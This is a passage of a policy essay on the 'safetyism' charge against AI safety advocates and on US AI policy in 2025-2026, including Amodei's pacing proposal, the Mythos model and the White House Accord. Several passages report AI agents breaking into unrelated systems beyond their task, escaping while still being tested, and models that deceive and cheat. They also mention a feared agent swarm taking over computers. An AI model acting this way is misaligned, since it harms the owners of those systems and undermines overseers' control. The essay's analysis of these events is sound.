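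California also provides a counterexample to the idea that people who want stricter rules for AI want stricter rules for everything. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans, and SB 79, which allows taller apartment buildings near public transport. The governor signed both within two weeks in the autumn of 2025. One legislator in one state cannot settle the matter, but his example shows that a politician can tighten rules in one area, loosen them in another, and get both laws passed.

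### What the grants show

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

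In March 2025 the same organisation started a fund to speed up growth, with at least $120 million to spend over three years. Good Ventures promised half. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, who helped start the progress studies movement, was among the other donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth*, the fund supports campaigns for more housing, cheaper clean energy, reform of clinical trials, and progress studies itself. Coefficient Giving describes the fund's aim as "accelerating technological progress", which an organisation that feared technology would be unlikely to pay for.

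The growth fund is much smaller than the AI fund, at about $40 million a year against $1 billion. A large part of the AI money pays for research, so the 25-to-1 ratio does not compare spending on stopping technology with spending on promoting it. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

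Grants are better evidence than opinions because they cost money, but they show the priorities of a few donors and their staff, which the wider movement may not share. When Open Philanthropy announced the fund, some effective altruists questioned whether it was a good use of money, and one guessed that its real purpose was to give the Democrats a more attractive programme. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, replied that general scientific research scores about 70 on the organisation's scale and a grant needs about 2,100, so the fund has to find projects that make research or policy about 30 times more effective than simply paying for more science. An organisation that chooses grants this way is making trade-offs, even if its figures are debatable.

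Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, one of the companies now building the most capable AI, also complicates the idea of two hostile camps.

### Buterin, Crawford and Cowen

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it causes deaths, but argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up, because some make it easier to attack and others make it easier to defend. He called this programme d/acc, where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential".

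To protect people from disease, he wanted to speed up work on air filtration, lamps that kill airborne viruses, early outbreak detection, and vaccines. To protect them from hackers, he wanted to speed up work on software with a mathematical proof that it works as specified. He also wanted tools that help people judge what is true without a central authority, such as prediction markets and the crowd-written notes on the social network X. In the longer term, he favoured brain-computer links so that people could keep up with AI rather than become its pets.

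In "d/acc: one year later", published in January 2025, he added conditions for slowing AI. He would begin with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI that does harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would need new signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running, and these bodies could not approve one machine without approving all of them. This would prevent favouritism, but it would also let a few institutions shut down most of the world's advanced computing, which is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. Another difficulty is that defence and attack often need the same tool. An AI that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help a thief get in.

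People in progress studies also disagree about AI safety. Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress and the commenter there who praised nuclear safety work, calls his position "solutionism", which means admitting that a technology is risky, finding out how, and treating the risks as engineering problems. In his replies to readers at Roots of Progress, he opposed a pause, heavy regulation and central control of AI. Even so, one reader suspected him of central planning because he kept writing "we". Another argued that nobody can make a technology safe in advance, since the real dangers only appear with use. A third said it was too early to worry while language models had "almost no control" over anything. That was a reasonable point in 2023, but companies have since given AI agents much more to do.

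Cowen was more willing to proceed with AI. In March 2023 he argued on his blog that AI would bring an upheaval comparable to the printing press, and that nobody at the start of such a change can see where it will lead. He thought extinction was one remote possibility among many, and that stopping was unrealistic because China would continue. Alexander replied that being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to think it will be fine, a mistake he called the "safe uncertainty fallacy". This is a good objection to Cowen's argument from ignorance, but not to his point about China. Cowen supported private technical work on AI safety, so even he and Crawford disagreed more about how much to say in public about extinction than about whether anyone should study it.

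### The heads of the AI companies

Some of the people who now want to slow AI down have promised as much from it as anyone. The main prediction in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and ending most cancers.

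Two years later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still expected AI to cure most major diseases within a decade. He said his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he now argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

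He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said that pacing progress did not mean halting it. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use extra time to learn from them, and he thought a year or two more could greatly reduce the risk.

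*Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei within hours. Altman runs OpenAI, and Musk builds rockets and brain implants as well as AI, so neither is easy to describe as a technophobe. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) even uses the phrase "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to sum up the case that pacing is the quicker route.

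Their agreement is weaker evidence of unselfish caution, because a company in the lead gains if everyone slows down together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to pace, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei has also criticised others who fear AI, in terms Andreessen might accept. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, talked about AI in a quasi-religious way and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Yudkowsky wants the halt that Amodei rejects,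 so the term "AI safety" covers people who disagree about the main policy question.

### Central control and awkward allies

Toner thinks the critics have noticed something real but misnamed it. She borrows the distinction between dynamists and stasists from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamists want a world of constant experiment and competition, in which people act on their own knowledge and correct mistakes as they go. Stasists, who may still love technology, want somebody in charge of it, detailed rules for everyone, and boards to which people with new ideas must justify themselves.

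Toner says several favourite policies of AI safety advocates fit that description. Many advocates assumed for years that it would be safer to have few leading AI projects, perhaps only one. Others tried to keep dangerous models in few hands, and in 2023 licences for training the most advanced systems became a standard recommendation. Toner helped run two workshops on licensing that summer, which concluded it was not feasible, at least then.

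Toner's least favourite paper on existential risk is Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. He argues that a civilisation could only be safe from every such technology if everyone in the world were under constant surveillance. The argument applies to all future inventions, not only AI, so it comes closer than anything else in this literature to a general suspicion of technology. Toner isn't sure whether Bostrom meant it as a recommendation, but she thinks the paper's tone has spread through much of the field.

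She accepts that the danger may be real. A world in which AI has killed or sidelined people wouldn't be dynamic in her sense, and she notes that more safety advocates have come to fear concentrated power. She prefers measures that help outsiders find mistakes, such as disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and independent audits. Alexander and Yudkowsky ought to like this approach, given what they say about drug regulators. *Who regulates the regulators?* describes how review boards tend to grow stricter after each scandal, and an AI agency could easily do the same.

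Campaigns create a different problem because they need many supporters, and some of their allies oppose other technologies too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Bannon's programme has had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who attacks attempts to enhance people with technology. Yudkowsky and Soares champion such attempts. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has long opposed nuclear power, discussed the dangers of AI on stage with Hinton in November 2025 and called for a moratorium on new data centres the next month.

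People who sign the same petition may hold different beliefs. Slashdot's *Luddite tech skeptics see bad outcomes for labor and humanity* summarises a 2024 article that groups Yudkowsky with modern Luddites but distinguishes his concern, the largest imaginable threats, from theirs, which is mostly jobs. But allies affect which laws pass. Legislators who hear from a coalition may respond to the complaint most of its members share, about electricity bills or lost work, and block data centres that pose no risk of extinction. Mowshowitz describes this danger with his dial, and a safety advocate's private enthusiasm for reactors does not prevent it.

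### How large an exception AGI would be

Supporting every technology except AGI could still mean giving up most new technology, if AGI would do most of the inventing. If Amodei's prediction is right and AI makes biology advance ten times as fast, nine tenths of the progress during those years would depend on AI. Someone who forbade AI would keep only the remaining tenth, even if they strongly supported medicine.

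How much is lost depends on how long the exception lasts. At the slow end of Amodei's range, AI would deliver a century of progress in biology in ten years. If a pause delayed the start by two years, the last of the resulting cures would arrive after 12 years instead of ten. Under a permanent ban, it would arrive after 100. Yudkowsky's moratorium could therefore sacrifice much more than Amodei's pacing, and only the moratorium could come close to the loss that Andreessen describes.

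Yudkowsky has been open about the technology he would give up. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He said he might make one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop it immediately if it complicated the ban. In their book, he and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and stopping people from publishing research on more efficient AI. These rules would affect much ordinary computing. Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard the loss as permanent, because they hope people with enhanced intelligence could eventually make superintelligence safe, but they don't say when.

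Critics who argue that AI is too large an exception to an otherwise pro-technology view must also account for the dangers of such a powerful technology. An AI that could do a century's biology in a decade would understand living things far better than any human laboratory, and people could use that knowledge to make diseases as well as cure them. The critics can reply that a very capable AI need not have bad aims, and that good safeguards could keep it out of the wrong hands. But then they have to show that those safeguards will be ready in time.

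## How the charge shaped US policy in 2025 and 2026

Opponents of AI safety developed a policy they call permissionless innovation long before any government was willing to adopt it. Free-market think tanks brought it to Washington.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, made the fullest case for permissionless innovation in his 2014 book, *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. His model is the early internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration chose to let private companies lead the growth of online commerce, and Thierer gives that choice much of the credit for American success on the web.

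For AI, he would start with existing law. A bank that turns down loan applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Consumer-protection agencies can pursue companies that lie about their software, and people who are harmed can sue. Lawmakers would write new rules only for gaps that experience reveals. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin similarly argued in a 2019 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, that most innovations do good and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should remove obstacles to innovation and add safeguards where necessary.

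Licensing shifts the burden of proof to developers, who have to satisfy an official before selling anything. The official will take the blame for a harmful product he approved but seldom for a useful one he delayed, so he has a reason to keep asking for more tests. Compulsory testing is milder if nobody can veto a release, but officials still have to guess which dangers to look for in a system with so many uses. The costs are also harder for small companies to bear, since ten million dollars of tests and paperwork would matter little to Google but could put a start-up out of business.

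The trouble with making rules after the harm is that somebody has to survive to make them. Liability weakens well before that point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company with assets A has a probability p of causing damage L, it can expect to pay

p × min(L, A),

while society can expect to lose p × L. Take a company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1 per cent risk of doing $20 trillion of damage. Its expected bill is $10 billion and society's expected loss is $200 billion, so fear of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than $10 billion on removing the risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a repair. When an AI does minor harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. This would help only if minor accidents of the right kind came first.

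Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and Castro and McLaughlin's principle assumes that the risks are reversible. They therefore disagree with AI safety advocates less than the slogans suggest. Many of those advocates think losing control over AI would be irreversible and catastrophic, but they would struggle to show that it is highly probable and immediate. Requiring all four conditions would rule out precautions against a ten per cent chance of extinction.

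### Washington adopts the argument

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results, but did not require them to get approval before releasing a model. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

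Vice President JD Vance took the argument to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. In a speech that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* revisits, he said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation might kill the industry as it was taking off, and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush their competitors. Andreessen had made both points before. Vance also said such summits tend to be too averse to risk, which is close to the charge of safetyism, but he acknowledged that some safety concerns remained.

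Other governments were moving the same way. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement and soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A G7 statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety". American pressure was not the only cause, because France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when it had a promising AI company to protect.

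In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that for too long people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. His department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The focus on demonstrable risks follows Thierer's approach, but the word "censorship" belongs to a different dispute, over what chatbots may say. Kraus finds the same confusion in Senator Ted Cruz, who accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship about race and gender.

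The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", but it also recommended research into how to understand and control AI systems, which is AI safety research. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, was less accommodating, and spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" and a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

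The administration had more trouble with the states. In 2024 Thierer had proposed a "learning period" during which states could not regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump signed an order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their own bills. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so California can still fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, its law on safety plans.

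### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it to only about 50 organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it and a new OpenAI model. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) reports the institute's conclusion that attackers with little skill could use either model to carry out extensive cyberattacks.

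Within weeks the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to 120 organisations and discussing a formal review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the country might need something like the drug approval process, which critics of precaution say causes avoidable deaths. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, and CAISI, the institute that Lutnick had renamed, became responsible for testing them.

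The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for all lawful purposes. Platformer reported that some officials were removing Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies.

Supporters of permissionless innovation can claim the episode as a success, since officials waited for evidence of a specific danger and then began to act, and no catastrophe happened in between. But officials had that evidence in time because Anthropic had tested the model and held it back, though no federal rule required it to do either. If a less careful developer had built such a model first, the government might have learned about the danger from an attack.

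Frazier, who works with several free-market think tanks, called the choice between accelerationists and doomers false. He argued that a country whose hospitals and water systems cannot withstand cyberattacks should not release the strongest hacking tools to everyone. He also thought that the president had no legal power to make developers submit to vetting, so Congress would have to pass a law. He wanted any such law to expire unless legislators renewed it, to keep it from becoming outdated as threats changed.

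On 21 May Trump called off an order on the subject a few hours before he was due to sign it. He said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the draft.

Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, the Treasury and two security agencies must devise a secret test of how well models can hack, and set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation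 While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order rules out licences and permits. Biden's order was stricter in this respect, because it required developers to report to the government.

### The backlash of autumn 2026

The argument intensified sharply in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction, and Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development.

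Sacks had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down by themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks argued the easiest way for the two companies to avoid superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Sacks rejected any suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and any approval process that would replace product liability. He is right to be suspicious when market leaders ask for permission to coordinate. But an agreement between competitors to hold back a product could raise antitrust concerns, and a company that slows down alone may let a less cautious rival take the lead. Liability is also less certain to restrain companies in the United States than in the European Union, where strict product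 liability extends to software from 9 December 2026. American courts have disagreed over whether software is a product.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI. He advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He saw no need for new regulation, and said companies should wait to release a product until they know it is safe. Waiting would deal with most faulty products, but it would not have prevented the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which escaped while the companies were still testing them. The day before Huang made these remarks, Trump had telephoned him on stage at another conference and called the growing concern about AI a "hoax".

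In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) revived the word "safetyism". Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, was criticizing effective altruism, some of whose followers give future people the same moral weight as the living. He says this tilts the scales so far "towards safetyism that innovation is impossible and freedom is intolerable". That is a fair complaint about arguments that rest on trillions of unborn people, but Amodei's case for pacing concerns people alive now. Thompson prefers to trust people to work things out as they go. If that ends in doomsday, he is content with New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die", which makes him about as unwilling to trade away freedom as a safetyist is to trade away safety.

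Matthew Petti made a more practical objection in the libertarian magazine Reason, under the headline "The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe". He argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the technology in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly, and that the public would lose its understanding of AI and the tools to defend itself. The restrictions on Mythos illustrate his point. An organisation outside the favoured 50 could not use the model to find holes in its own software. But general release would have given the same tool to attackers, who need only one hole, while defenders have to find and repair them all. It therefore makes sense to delay release to give defenders time to catch up, but not to make the monopoly permanent.

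Petti also treats the more optimistic ending of "AI 2027", a world government under a benevolent AI, as the clearest statement of what effective altruists want. Many safety advocates would settle for much less, such as outside audits and published safety plans. These would make AI companies more open without requiring a monopoly.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and saying that liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Posts in all nine categories spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or political groups funded by the AI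 industry, such as Leading the Future. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston has a stake in the dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns against what it sees as recklessness at AI companies. He searched for accounts already making these attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all critics have ties to the industry, and he names several prominent critics with no known ties. A sudden spike doesn't prove coordination either, because a resignation that drew 173 million views would provoke replies without anyone organising them. His evidence does show that interested parties amplified the backlash. He acknowledges that the other side has money too, and Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a political group that favours AI regulation. As with Andreessen's bootleggers, these interests don't settle whether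 the arguments are right.

### The Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after he called the concern a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord's title is misleading, because an order issued the same day directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that the legal definition stays the same.

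*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which suggests he saw the Accord as an alternative to regulation.

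The companies agreed on deadlines when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A company that ignored its auditor's findings would break no rule in the Accord, but it could be fined for ignoring SB 53.

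Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, had concluded by May that officials now knew safety concerns were more than hand-wringing. Their actions that spring support a narrower reading, that they took hacking seriously but not necessarily loss of control. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital is following instructions, whereas Yudkowsky fears a model that does things nobody asked for. An official could accept every finding about Mythos and still consider loss of control science fiction. The June order fits this reading, since its secret test measures hacking ability and would not reveal whether a model had aims of its own.

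Another explanation is political. Voters were angry about data centres, and Johnston cites polling which suggests that AI's importance to the public grew more in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the previous year. Congressional elections were due in November. A voluntary pact let the president respond without giving up his opposition to regulation.

Cybersecurity and politics don't fully explain what the companies promised in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "monitor the alignment of models" and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls address the risk of an AI acting against its makers' wishes, as the agents had done that year. The administration had accepted a modest version of the worry about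 control, limited to failures that a company can check for in its own computer logs. It had not accepted that such a failure could end in extinction, and it had made no federal rule requiring a company to stop if an auditor found one.
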